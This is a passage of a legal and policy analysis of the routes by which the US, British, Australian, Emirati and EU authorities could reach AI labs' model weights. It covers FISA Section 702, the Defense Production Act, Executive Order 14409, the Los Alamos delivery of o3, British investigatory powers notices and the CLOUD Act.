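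Agencies can use Section 702 only to acquire "foreign intelligence information", but this requirement might be easier to satisfy than the need for a lawful target. The term includes information that relates to the ability of the United States to protect itself against attack by a foreign power. If the information concerns a US person, it must be necessary for that purpose, not just related to it. Government lawyers could argue that the weights of a model with exceptional hacking skills meet even the stricter test, but agencies would still need a lawful target.

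### Could the duty to assist cover weights?

The duty to provide "all information, facilities, or assistance" covers only help that is necessary for the surveillance of a foreign target, and an agency does not need a model's weights to read someone's chat history.

If a lab saved long conversations as lists of numbers that only its model could interpret, instead of as text, an agency might argue that it needed the model's weights to read them. The lab could offer to run the model itself and deliver the text, so it would still be hard to argue that handing over the weights was necessary. The surveillance court's rulings are classified when it issues them, so the public might not know if the government had ever tried this argument.

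Access to equipment is a more realistic concern. The Brennan Center argued that many businesses could not isolate the messages of specific targets, and might therefore have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) direct access to their communications equipment. An AI lab can presumably isolate a given account's conversations, since it shows them to the user. But if a lab did give NSA staff access to the machines that run its chatbot, they would be close to the model's weights, which are held in the memory of the same chips that process users' messages while the model is running.

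A directive to collect those messages would not authorize anyone to copy the weights. Whether the visiting staff could copy them anyway would depend on the lab's security and on how closely its engineers supervised the visit. Section 702 could therefore let the government get weights that the law does not permit it to take, and a verifier who read only the statute would not notice.

### Foreign labs that use American servers

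A foreign lab that stores its weights with an American cloud company is more exposed to Section 702 than an American lab. A French lab that rents storage in Virginia, for example, is not a US person and is outside the United States, so an agency can target it. Section 702 directives go to providers such as the cloud company, and emptywheel points out that they generally apply to stored data as well as data in transit. The lab sent the weights over a network to store them, and American law defines electronic communications broadly enough to include transfers of data. The agency would also have to treat the weights as foreign intelligence information. That seems possible for an advanced model, because the term includes information about a foreign territory that relates to US national defense.

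No court is known to have approved this reasoning, but each step follows the law's wording fairly closely. The cloud company would have to keep the directive secret, so the French lab would probably never find out.

The lab would have some protection. The certification sets the scope of the surveillance and may not cover foreign AI companies, although outsiders cannot check because the court's March 2026 order is unpublished. Encryption would help more, because a provider cannot hand over readable data without the key. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* explains this for messages and backups. If the French lab kept the only key in Paris, the agency would get a file it could not use. This would protect the weights only in storage, because the lab would normally have to decrypt them on the cloud company's machines to run the model in Virginia.

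Most of the American debate about Section 702 concerns Americans' privacy. For model weights, foreign labs have more reason to worry about Section 702 than American labs do.

### Individual orders under FISA

FISA's original procedure, which has no expiry date, will matter more if Section 702 is not renewed. With the Attorney General's approval, federal officers apply to the surveillance court and describe the target, the information they want and how long they need. The judge hears only the government's side and must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent before approving the application.

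This would be very difficult to show for an ordinary American lab. It could be easier for a foreign one, because FISA's definition of a foreign power includes an entity that a foreign government directs and controls. The more influence a state has over its labs, the stronger the American government's case for spying on them. It would be hard to argue that the French government directs and controls a private lab in France, so the end of Section 702 would give that lab's data on American servers some real protection.

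Agents are more likely to come across an American lab's weights in a case against an individual. If the FBI suspects that an engineer is spying for a foreign government, it can ask the court for a physical-search order. This lets agents secretly enter premises or examine property that the suspect owns, uses or possesses, and copy what they find. The order would clearly cover the engineer's laptop and might also cover the machines he uses at work. The court can order a landlord or custodian, which might include the lab, to help and to keep the search secret. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorize the search first and apply to the court within seven days.

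If the engineer had copied the weights to his laptop, the agents would have a copy too. They would have good reason to keep it, both as evidence and to work out what the foreign government might have received. The court's order would restrict how they used it. The lab would probably be grateful for the investigation, but the government would still have obtained the weights, which would break a strict promise to keep them within the lab. The drafters of an agreement might want an exception for recovered copies.

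The President can also authorize some surveillance for up to a year without a court order. This power would not reach a commercial lab, because it is limited to communications channels that only foreign powers use and to technical intelligence from property they openly and exclusively control, such as an embassy.

### Business records and national security letters

FISA's business-records power used to be much broader. From 2001 to 2020, Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act let the FBI ask the surveillance court for "any tangible things" relevant to certain national security investigations. These might have included a drive containing model weights. Congress let that version lapse in March 2020, and the older, narrower rule returned.

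The FBI can now use the power to get records from only four types of business: transport companies, hotels and similar accommodation, storage facilities, and vehicle rental companies. An AI lab is none of these. The FBI must also give the court reason to believe that the records concern a foreign power or its agent. It might argue that a data center that rents out space for servers is a storage facility, but even then it would get only the data center's records about a customer, not the files on the customer's machines. If Congress restored the 2001 wording, a verifier would have to reassess this power.

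A national security letter is a demand that a senior FBI official can issue without a judge's approval. In investigations of international terrorism or foreign spying, the FBI can use one to ask a communications company for a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records. Other laws allow similar letters for bank records, credit reports and some records about government employees with access to classified information. None of these letters can be used to get the contents of messages or a company's own software.

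The letters are notorious mainly for their secrecy. The FBI can forbid the recipient to reveal the letter if an official certifies that disclosure could endanger national security, interfere with an investigation or cause certain other harms. The recipient can still consult a lawyer and challenge the letter or the ban in court. The secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to know what a company has given the government, but it does not allow the FBI to demand model weights. At most, an agency could use the phone records of a lab's staff to work out who has access to the weights.

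### Warrants and subpoenas

Ordinary criminal investigative tools are less well known in this debate, but they are better suited to obtaining model weights. Before issuing a search warrant, a judge must find probable cause that the search will produce evidence of a crime, its proceeds or the means of committing it. Agents can then seize or copy electronic files. The warrant does not require a foreign target, and the owner of the files does not have to be a suspect.

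Suppose a lab accuses a rival of hiring one of its engineers to steal a model. The rival's weights could be evidence of the theft, or the stolen property itself, and a judge could allow agents to copy them.

A grand jury subpoena is easier to get because a federal prosecutor can issue one, on behalf of the citizens who decide whether to bring charges, without a judge's prior approval. The prosecutor can use it to demand documents, data or other objects. The lab can ask a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena if it is unreasonable or oppressive, and would almost certainly do so if the subpoena covered its most valuable model. The lab could instead offer test results, or let an expert examine the model on its premises, as companies often do with source code in lawsuits.

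These powers are also less secret. Agents who search a building normally leave a copy of the warrant and a list of what they took. Federal grand jury rules do not require witnesses to keep quiet. Courts can make exceptions, but in many cases the lab could lawfully tell a foreign inspector what had happened.

But an intelligence agency could not simply use these powers itself. If it wanted to use a model for hacking, it would have no crime to investigate, and a prosecutor who invented one would risk a public defeat in court. Prosecutors may give intelligence agencies foreign intelligence that they come across in a criminal case, but whether an American lab's weights would count as foreign intelligence is as uncertain here as it is under FISA.

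### The likeliest legal route

| Power | What it reaches | Who approves it | Could it yield a US lab's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 directive | Data of foreign targets abroad | Court approves yearly rules; agencies choose targets | Only if a target holds a copy, or through misuse of access to equipment |
| FISA surveillance order | Communications of a foreign power or its agent | Surveillance court | Only if the target sends them |
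| FISA physical-search order | Property that a foreign power or its agent owns, uses or possesses | Surveillance court | Yes, in a spying case |
| FISA business-records order | Records of four types of business | Surveillance court | No |
| National security letter | Certain customer, financial and credit records | Senior FBI official | No |
| Search warrant | Evidence, proceeds or means of a crime | Judge | Yes, if connected with a crime |
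| Grand jury subpoena | Documents, data and objects | Prosecutor; a judge if challenged | Yes, if relevant and reasonable |

The two best-known powers, Section 702 and national security letters, are among the least likely legal routes to an American lab's weights. A warrant or subpoena is a more plausible route, but mostly as a by-product of a criminal case. None of these laws gives an American agency a general power like the one in Article 14 of China's National Intelligence Law.

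The US government still has other ways to reach American weights. An agency that wants to use a model can offer the lab a contract, and the President can invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over industry for national defense. The agency therefore has little reason to start with surveillance law. A US promise not to use Section 702 against American labs would give up very little, and a foreign verifier should not rely on it much. The same promise would matter more to foreign labs that keep their weights on American servers.

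## How else can the US government obtain a lab's weights?

Besides collecting intelligence, the US government buys AI, regulates it and helps companies defend themselves against foreign spies. Each of these roles can bring it closer to a lab's weights than Section 702 does. In 2025 OpenAI delivered the weights of its latest reasoning model to a government nuclear weapons laboratory, under a partnership announced months earlier. Such access is legally voluntary, but a company negotiating with the government knows that officials might respond to a refusal by, for example, invoking the Defense Production Act.

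### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Act dates from the Korean War and lets the President direct private companies in the name of national defense. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains how it might apply to an AI lab. It contains four relevant powers:

- With a priority order, the government can make a company fill its order before anyone else's. Agencies do this regularly, including for software. At an AI lab, they would go to the front of the queue for the same service that other customers buy.
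- The President can compel any company he finds capable of the work to accept a contract and carry it out.
- He can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. The government rationed aluminum and copper during the Korean War, but has barely used the allocation power since.
- He can require companies to supply information. The Biden administration used this power to make AI developers report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights, under an executive order that has since been rescinded.

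The Act is temporary, but Congress has extended it many times. When Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026, it was due to expire in September. By mid-September the expiry date was in December 2026, according to Phillips (2026), *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*. A verifier should therefore not take much comfort from an expiry date, or even from a short lapse.

### Could it reach existing weights?

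Rozenshtein wrote his analysis because the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He considered two possible demands: that Anthropic provide Claude without the contract terms that forbid certain uses, or that it retrain Claude without its safety restrictions. He did not discuss a demand for a copy of the weights, but much of his reasoning also applies to one.

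A priority order would probably not be enough to obtain a lab's weights. It moves the government up the queue for something the company already sells, and a lab that keeps its weights private sells the model's answers, not the weights. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject a priority order for "an item not supplied", which seems to describe private weights well. But the regulations also allow the Commerce Department to overrule that objection, and a lab that has already delivered weights to one government customer would have trouble arguing that it does not supply them.

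Compelled contracts are more promising for the government. The main legal question is whether it can force a company to provide something the company does not normally offer. Rozenshtein reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security think it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, replies that Congress would have needed to authorize this clearly. The Supreme Court has become skeptical of agencies that claim sweeping powers under vague statutes, and recently struck down the core of the administration's emergency tariffs on that ground.

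The government could answer that the weights already exist, so the lab would only have to copy a file. This would weaken the lab's best precedent. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and in one of the cases a magistrate judge in New York refused to order it. But the FBI was relying on a much weaker law, as Rozenshtein notes, and wanted Apple to build something new. The same point would also weaken a lab's free speech argument. Forcing a company to retrain its model may compel it to express values it rejects, but it is harder to see what a company expresses by copying a file.

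With a copy of the weights, the Pentagon could retrain the model itself. It could therefore ask the lab for the weights and avoid the objections the lab would raise to an order to retrain the model.

The allocation power has the broadest wording, but it fits weights badly because governments allocate scarce things, and weights are a file that anyone can copy. The chips that run the model are scarce and count more naturally as "facilities", so the President might have a stronger legal case if he reserved part of a lab's data center for military use of the model. The weights would then stay in the building, though it is unclear whether that would satisfy a promise to keep them within the lab.

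The information-gathering power seems the least suitable. Weights are information in a loose sense, but using the power to demand a company's main product as a report would stretch it considerably. The government could more easily justify demanding a report on where the weights are stored and how the lab protects them, which would help an agency planning to get the weights some other way.

A lab that received an order would have to decide quickly whether to comply. Refusal can bring criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which it might get within days. That works for a service, which the company can stop providing if it wins. It works badly for weights because, although a judge can order the government to delete its copy, the lab would have difficulty verifying the deletion. The lab would therefore want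 a ruling before delivering the weights, but might have to risk the penalties to get one.

The government's legal case for obtaining weights is therefore probably stronger than its case for forced retraining, but weaker than its case for using an existing service on new terms. No court has settled the question. Phillips reported in September 2026 that the Act was still untested against frontier models.

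### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms.

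When Anthropic held out, the Pentagon instead labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it. This was odd after the original threat to use the Defense Production Act, because an order under that law would have implied that the military could not do without Anthropic's technology.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the wider ban on Claude. On April 8 an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a Pentagon designation made under a separate statute, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The two rulings left Anthropic barred from Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges seemed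 to doubt that they could second-guess Hegseth.

On August 27 the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, struck down the designation before her and ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with the company after labeling it a risk. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) predicted that the government would appeal. The Washington case was still pending at that point.

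Anthropic kept its limits on use but lost military business and spent months in litigation. Rozenshtein cites reports that other leading labs had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted them for classified work. He suggests that Hegseth did not need to win in court, because a credible threat might be enough to change companies' behavior.

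A foreign verifier can learn from this episode mainly because Anthropic resisted. The public learned of the threat within about a day and could later read court rulings about the dispute. A lab that gave in to a similar threat over its weights would have no reason to sue, and the verifier might never learn of the threat.

### Early access to new models

In June 2026 the government created a regular channel through which it can see new models before customers do. Executive Order 14409, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. It works in three steps:

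1. The agencies develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, whom the government may help to choose.

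The order does not define "access" or mention weights. In ordinary usage, someone has access to a model if they can send it questions and read the answers. An agency can measure a model's hacking skill that way while the weights stay on the lab's servers. On this reading, the order gives the NSA much the same access that customers get, but earlier.

Agencies may want more than query access. The tests are classified, so the NSA is unlikely to want to send them to a company's ordinary servers. It might prefer to run the model on a classified network, which would require a copy of the weights there. The order also makes access subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. An agency that stored a copy would need all of these protections, but most of them would also make sense if it only queried the model, so they do not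 establish whether agencies want a copy.

The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), written for its clients, lists several points still to be worked out, including how model weights would be handled, what materials developers would provide, and who would receive them.

A foreign verifier would want to know whether a developer can satisfy the framework without handing over weights, whether an agency that receives them must delete them after 30 days, and whether the NSA may use a model for its own operations during that time or only test it. The finished framework may answer these questions, but the administration has not published it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says officials reportedly completed it in early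 August. Several senators have written to the administration to ask what it contains.

In May 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, announced that major companies would share unreleased models with the government for safety and security tests. The announcement was no longer on the department's website by the time Trump signed the June order, according to Style Magazine's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*. It is unclear whether "share", like "access", includes handing over the weights.

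### How voluntary is it?

Executive Order 14409 states that nothing in its section on new models authorizes a mandatory licensing or approval requirement. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Export controls normally require a company to get a license before sending certain goods or technology abroad, but these forced Anthropic to withdraw the models from public use altogether.

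The two measures are formally compatible, because the disclaimer in Executive Order 14409 covers only one section and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. But developers could now see that the government was able to take a leading model off the market, whatever the order said about licensing.

On June 26, OpenAI previewed its next release, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners, explaining that the government had asked it to start that way. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared the wider release in early July. The Center for American Progress concludes that the system is voluntary in name only, but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate because the model's hacking skills were a real concern.

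Both episodes were about who could use a model and when, and nothing in the Center's account suggests that the Commerce Department asked for weights. But officials could use the same pressure to get them. An official could tell a lab that the review of its new model would go faster if the NSA had its own copy. The lab would weigh the risk of sharing the file against a delayed launch, and might well agree. A verifier who asked to see every order the lab had received would not learn of the request, because it was never issued as an order.

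On September 29, 2026, Trump signed another executive order on AI, and technology executives signed a separate accord. Neither appears to change the terms of access. The order makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred name for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The accord, which Trump likened to a constitution, asks companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves, according to a summary in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). If that summary is complete, the June order and the unpublished framework still determine what the government can see before a release.

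### The delivery to Los Alamos

The clearest case of the US government obtaining a lab's private weights involved no publicly known threat. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory, which works on nuclear weapons, announced a partnership with OpenAI to install one of the company's reasoning models on Venado, a new supercomputer. Los Alamos said it would move the machine to a classified network. Microsoft was to help with the deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025).

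In May 2025, an OpenAI representative accompanied by armed security delivered the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases. Joshua Keating reported this in April 2026 in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 on a classified network by late August. Researchers at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories, which also work on nuclear weapons, share the machine. The work includes studying how plutonium ages and finding safeguards against biological threats. Vox reports that scientists use the model from their desktops much as other people use ChatGPT.

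Los Alamos belongs to the Department of Energy, but a contractor, Triad National Security, manages it, so whether "the government" holds the weights depends slightly on definitions. The laboratory's director called Venado a government computing resource, and an agreement that treated it as anything else would invite evasion. Anyone drafting a promise to keep weights within the AI lab should name contractor-run government sites explicitly.

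OpenAI probably has little control over this copy. The laboratory's computers are not connected to the internet, so the company presumably cannot monitor the model's use or switch it off remotely. Neither Vox nor the laboratory says whether staff can make further copies, or what happens to the file when the partnership ends. The contract may well forbid copying, but a foreign verifier would have to trust that it does.

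The copy will also become outdated. OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6 by June 2026, and a laboratory that wanted to keep up would need new deliveries. Los Alamos would want them. Its head of high-performance computing told Vox he was surprised how fast people became dependent on the model, and the laboratory planned two more supercomputers for AI in 2026, one of them for weapons research. Each delivery would give the host a better model, but it would also give a verifier another chance to notice the transfer.

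This case is well documented because the laboratory and the company announced the partnership and officials showed a reporter around the machine. It proves that private weights have reached a US government site, but it is little evidence of how often this happens when the parties prefer not to disclose it.

### Other classified networks

In May 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a national security directive.

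These eight cases should not be counted as transfers like the one to Los Alamos. A classified network is closed to people without clearance, but the government does not necessarily own or run every computer on it. Cloud companies operate data centers for classified work, and a lab can place a model there for an agency to query. The agency can then use the model while a contractor holds the weights.

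| Where the model runs | Who could copy the weights | What the lab could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's own servers | The lab's staff | Record use, refuse requests, switch the model off |
| A cloud company's classified data center | The cloud company's cleared staff, or an agency with their help | Depends on the contract and on who holds the encryption keys |
| A government-owned computer | The people who run it for the agency | Little, beyond relying on the contract |

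It is debatable whether a lab's weights are safe from the government in a contractor's data center. The contractor has obligations to the lab and a commercial reason to respect them, so an agency could not simply take the weights. But the staff have government clearances, the work is secret, and the agency is a valuable customer. If the agency asked for the weights, the people best placed to object might be unable to tell anyone outside. A verifier should rate this arrangement as safer than a government computer, but not by a wide margin.

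Public announcements seldom make clear whether the government has received a model's weights. "Deploy" can describe any row of the table, from providing a remote service to handing over drives. OpenAI says only that it deployed reasoning models on Venado. Without Vox's report, an outsider would not know about the physical handover, although the name of a government supercomputer is a strong hint.

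### Help with security

Labs may also invite the government in because they need protection. A company can defend itself against ordinary criminals, but a foreign intelligence service can bribe staff, plant spies and exploit flaws that no one else knows about. The host government's agencies know the most about such attacks.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares ways the US government could help secure frontier AI, drawing on seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The lightest is voluntary cooperation. Government and labs would share intelligence and develop standards together, and labs could use government programs for vetting staff and for penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The strictest is a new law requiring developers of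 high-risk models to submit security plans, admit inspectors and undergo government penetration tests.

Penetration tests, inspections and staff vetting give the government most of what it would need to take a lab's weights, though none of them requires the lab to hand the weights over. A successful penetration tester finds a route to the weights and describes it in a report. Inspectors learn where the lab stores the files. Vetting shows which employees have access to them, and may reveal debts or family ties that an intelligence service could exploit. A lab would normally fix the flaws that testers found, but it cannot change its staff or buildings as easily.

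How much this matters depends on which agency does the work. Mitch and colleagues would place the strictest regime under a new institute in the Commerce Department, which is less worrying than putting it under an intelligence service. Executive Order 14409, however, gives the NSA a role in setting up a voluntary clearinghouse to find and validate software flaws and coordinate their repair. The NSA also conducts foreign surveillance, so it has uses for a flaw besides fixing it. China's rules on reporting flaws create a similar conflict of interest, although Chinese companies must take part.

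Mitch and colleagues rate self-regulation with voluntary cooperation lowest for security, and think that the strict government regime has the best prospect of stopping foreign states. If they are right, the arrangement that best protects the weights from third parties also brings the host government closest to the weights. A state that promised both to protect the weights from theft and to keep its own agencies away from them would find that keeping one promise made the other harder to keep.

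A lab could reduce the conflict somewhat by letting testers attack a copy of its systems that holds random numbers in place of the real weights. The testers would still learn how the defenses work, but a successful attack would not give them the model. Most labs will probably judge the remaining risk from their own government to be smaller than the risk from foreign spies, and accept the help. A foreign verifier may consider the lab's government the larger risk.

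## Which governments have a claim when a lab works in several countries?

Large AI labs often have more than one host government. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. A lab may also rent servers in a third country from a cloud company based in a fourth. The government of each country may be able to give orders to someone who holds the model's weights or could fetch them.

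### One lab, five governments

Suppose a lab's parent company is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in San Francisco. Its London subsidiary employs 200 researchers, some of whom can download the weights. The finished model runs in Abu Dhabi, in a data center owned by an American cloud company, and people in Europe and Australia use it as a chatbot.

| Government | Its link to the lab | Whom it could order | What it could demand |
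|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Parent company and cloud company | Both companies | Files that either company controls, in any country |
| United Kingdom | Subsidiary and researchers | The subsidiary; the parent in some cases | Help with state hacking, and services for intelligence agencies |
| United Arab Emirates | Data center | The people who run the site | Entry to the building and its machines |
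| European Union | Users | The lab, as supplier of the model | Access to the model for evaluation |
| Australia | Users | The lab, as supplier of an online service | Technical help for police and domestic intelligence |

The EU and Australia have none of this lab's staff or servers within reach, so they depend mainly on the lab's wish to keep doing business there. The UAE's officers, by contrast, can physically enter the lab's building there, whatever the country's statutes allow.

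A government can also influence where copies are kept. *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UAE's data-residency rules limited Amazon's ability to keep backups in other countries, which mattered when Iranian strikes disabled two of the company's three data centers in the region. If similar rules covered model weights, a lab might struggle to leave quickly.

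### British hacking warrants

The British power that best fits model weights is the targeted equipment interference warrant, which authorizes state hacking. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act* (2016), such a warrant lets an agency interfere with equipment to obtain communications, equipment data or "any other information". The equipment can belong to a particular organization or be in a particular place. A file of weights is clearly information, so the agency can seek it without seeking anyone's messages. A minister issues the warrant to an intelligence agency, on grounds that include national security, and a Judicial Commissioner (a senior judge who oversees these powers) must approve it.

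The agency can hack the lab by itself or look for help. The *Investigatory Powers Act* (2016) lets it serve a copy of the warrant on anyone who might be able to help, even abroad. But only telecommunications operators have a duty to help, and British courts can enforce that duty only against people and companies in the United Kingdom. In the example, the agency could require help from the London subsidiary if the subsidiary counts as an operator. It could also approach one of the researchers directly, and she could decline. If she agreed and copied the weights in accordance with the warrant, her conduct would be lawful for all purposes in Britain, but an American prosecutor might still call it theft of trade secrets.

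Under British law, whether an AI lab is a telecommunications operator depends on what it does. The Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025) calls the definition intentionally broad and says it includes cloud services. Apps and websites count only insofar as they provide a telecommunications service. A communication can be data of any kind or signals between a person and a thing, so a chatbot conversation probably qualifies. A lab that offers a chatbot to the British public is therefore likely to be an operator. The case is weaker for a subsidiary that only does research, although a government lawyer could argue that its internal network makes it one.

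### Two kinds of secret notice

British ministers can also give operators standing instructions under Part 9 of the Act (*Miscellaneous and general provisions*). A technical capability notice requires a company to be able to carry out warrants quickly. It can require the company to keep the ability to remove encryption that the company itself applied. The government still needs a separate warrant or authorization to obtain any data.

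For an AI lab, the main danger is a notice combined with a hacking warrant. An operator only has to take reasonably practicable steps under a hacking warrant, but the law judges what is practicable as if the company had already done everything its notice required. Suppose a lab designed its storage so that nobody, including its own engineers, could extract readable weights. A notice could conceivably require the lab to keep a way in, and it could not then answer a warrant by saying that it had none. However, a notice can impose only obligations listed in regulations that Parliament has approved, and ministers must consider feasibility and cost. The Home Office also says it will not require companies with fewer than 10,000 users to build hacking or interception capabilities.

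The British government can send a technical capability notice to a company abroad and require it to act abroad. But British courts can enforce the notice there only if it relates to interception or communications data. The parent company in San Francisco could therefore ignore a notice about hacking its equipment with less legal risk than its London subsidiary.

A national security notice goes only to operators in the United Kingdom, but it is much less specific. It can require any steps that the minister considers proportionate and necessary for national security, including services that help an intelligence agency work more effectively. Running a private copy of a model for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, would fit that wording well. A demand for the weights is more doubtful, because ministers cannot use a national security notice mainly to get something that requires a warrant.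 An agency needs a warrant to break into a lab's servers, but it is less clear that it needs one to tell the lab to copy its own weights. The Home Office's published examples are more modest, such as sending a communication by a safer route or maintaining a pool of trusted staff.

A Judicial Commissioner must approve either kind of notice, which lapses after two years unless the government renews it. The recipient and its employees need the minister's permission to reveal that the notice exists. The code of practice lists cases in which the minister might give it, including disclosure to legal advisers, to oversight bodies and in "other circumstances" approved in advance. Britain could use that last category to let labs speak to treaty inspectors without changing the law, but the British government would still decide what the inspectors heard.

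### The notice to Apple

The best-documented technical capability notice went to Apple. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the encryption keys for an iCloud account on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read the account even with a warrant. Apple withdrew the feature from Britain in February 2025 after receiving the notice, as Martin (2026) recounts in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*.

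Apple also took the government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. A later judgment by the three judges in the case, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), describes what happened next. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door". In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued another order in September. Apple's first case ended because circumstances had changed, and the company began a second in July 2026. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* links the end of the first case to the revised order and adds that the encryption feature remained unavailable to British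 customers.

All this time the Home Office would neither confirm nor deny that there was a notice. In February 2026 the ICO, the British information regulator, accepted this answer to a request from the public (*Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). On November 19, 2026, the tribunal rejected that answer and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. The judges found that ministers, senior officials or their advisers had authorized newspaper briefings about an order that the government officially refused to discuss (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*).

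The notice's contents are still secret. Liberty (2026), a civil liberties group with its own case against these powers, describes it as an order to weaken encryption for British iCloud users. The government says the notice only requires Apple to maintain its ability to help the police and intelligence agencies. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects a full hearing in the first half of 2027. One of Apple's arguments concerns whether the power covers interception outside the United Kingdom. The answer will matter to any lab that serves British users from servers elsewhere.

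Official confirmation of a single notice took almost two years, even though the recipient was one of the world's richest companies and the US President had publicly criticized the demand. Two members of the US Congress wrote to the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the Attorney General, the Vice President and their staff, but had forbidden it to go into more detail with Congress. A treaty inspector would probably need similar permission. A notice about a lab's weights might attract much less attention, since the lab would not have to withdraw a product that millions of people use.

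### Australia's limit on "systemic weakness"

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 covers almost anyone who provides an online service with at least one user in the country. A technical assistance notice under the Act requires a company to help in a way it already can, while a technical capability notice requires it to build a new means of helping. The police and the domestic intelligence service can use both kinds of notice. The foreign intelligence and signals agencies, which might be keener to have a powerful model, can only request voluntary help. Disclosing a notice without authorization is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

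The Act forbids notices that would make a company build a "systemic weakness" into its products or stop it from repairing one. A systemic weakness is one that affects a whole class of technology, but the definition excludes a weakness that the company introduces selectively into technology connected with a particular person. The drafters were thinking of a suspect's phone, and wanted to let agencies ask for a way into it but not into every phone of the same model.

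This limit would not help a lab much, because copying weights creates no weakness for other users. Even an order to weaken the lab's storage might be legal, because Australian law normally treats a company as a person, and the weakness would affect only that company's machines. Two other limits would help more. A notice cannot replace a warrant where the law requires one, and a company that has to act abroad can defend itself against a fine by proving that compliance would have broken the law there.

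### The European Commission's open power

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, provides for access to models for regulation rather than spying. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, if the company's documents are not enough to show whether it complies with the Act, or if the Commission wants to investigate serious risks to the Union as a whole. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

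The Commission can ask to query the model through its normal programming interface or to use "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 92 does not mention weights. If evaluators had to examine the model's internal workings, the Commission could argue that "further appropriate technical means" include the weights, and the lab could offer to let the evaluators work on its servers.

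RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from a British defense think tank, contrasts this published power with the American framework for early access, whose threshold for covered models is classified. It also reports that labs are reluctant to give the Commission's AI Office access because it is a regulator. The European arrangement is much easier for a verifier to deal with because the Commission must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and the lab can challenge a fine in the EU's court. The Commission also has no foreign intelligence service of its own that would want to run the model.

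### The CLOUD Act and Microsoft's testimony

Under American law, the government's access to data often depends on which company controls the data, not where it is stored. The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018, settled that an American order can reach data a company stores abroad. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020), co-written by the law professor Peter Swire, explains that the company must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" regardless of location.

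In the example, the American cloud company holds the lab's files in Abu Dhabi, so a US judge's warrant could require it to produce them. The Act gives agencies no new grounds for demands. They still need a warrant or another order, subject to the existing limits on it. A cloud company also does not have to break encryption if it lacks the key.

"Control" is the most flexible of the three terms. Some American courts ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the file, while others ask whether it could get the file in practice. A parent company can usually get files from a subsidiary it fully owns, so it would meet either test. Courts ask much the same question when a prosecutor subpoenas a company's own documents, so the lab could not avoid a subpoena by keeping its only copy in the London office.

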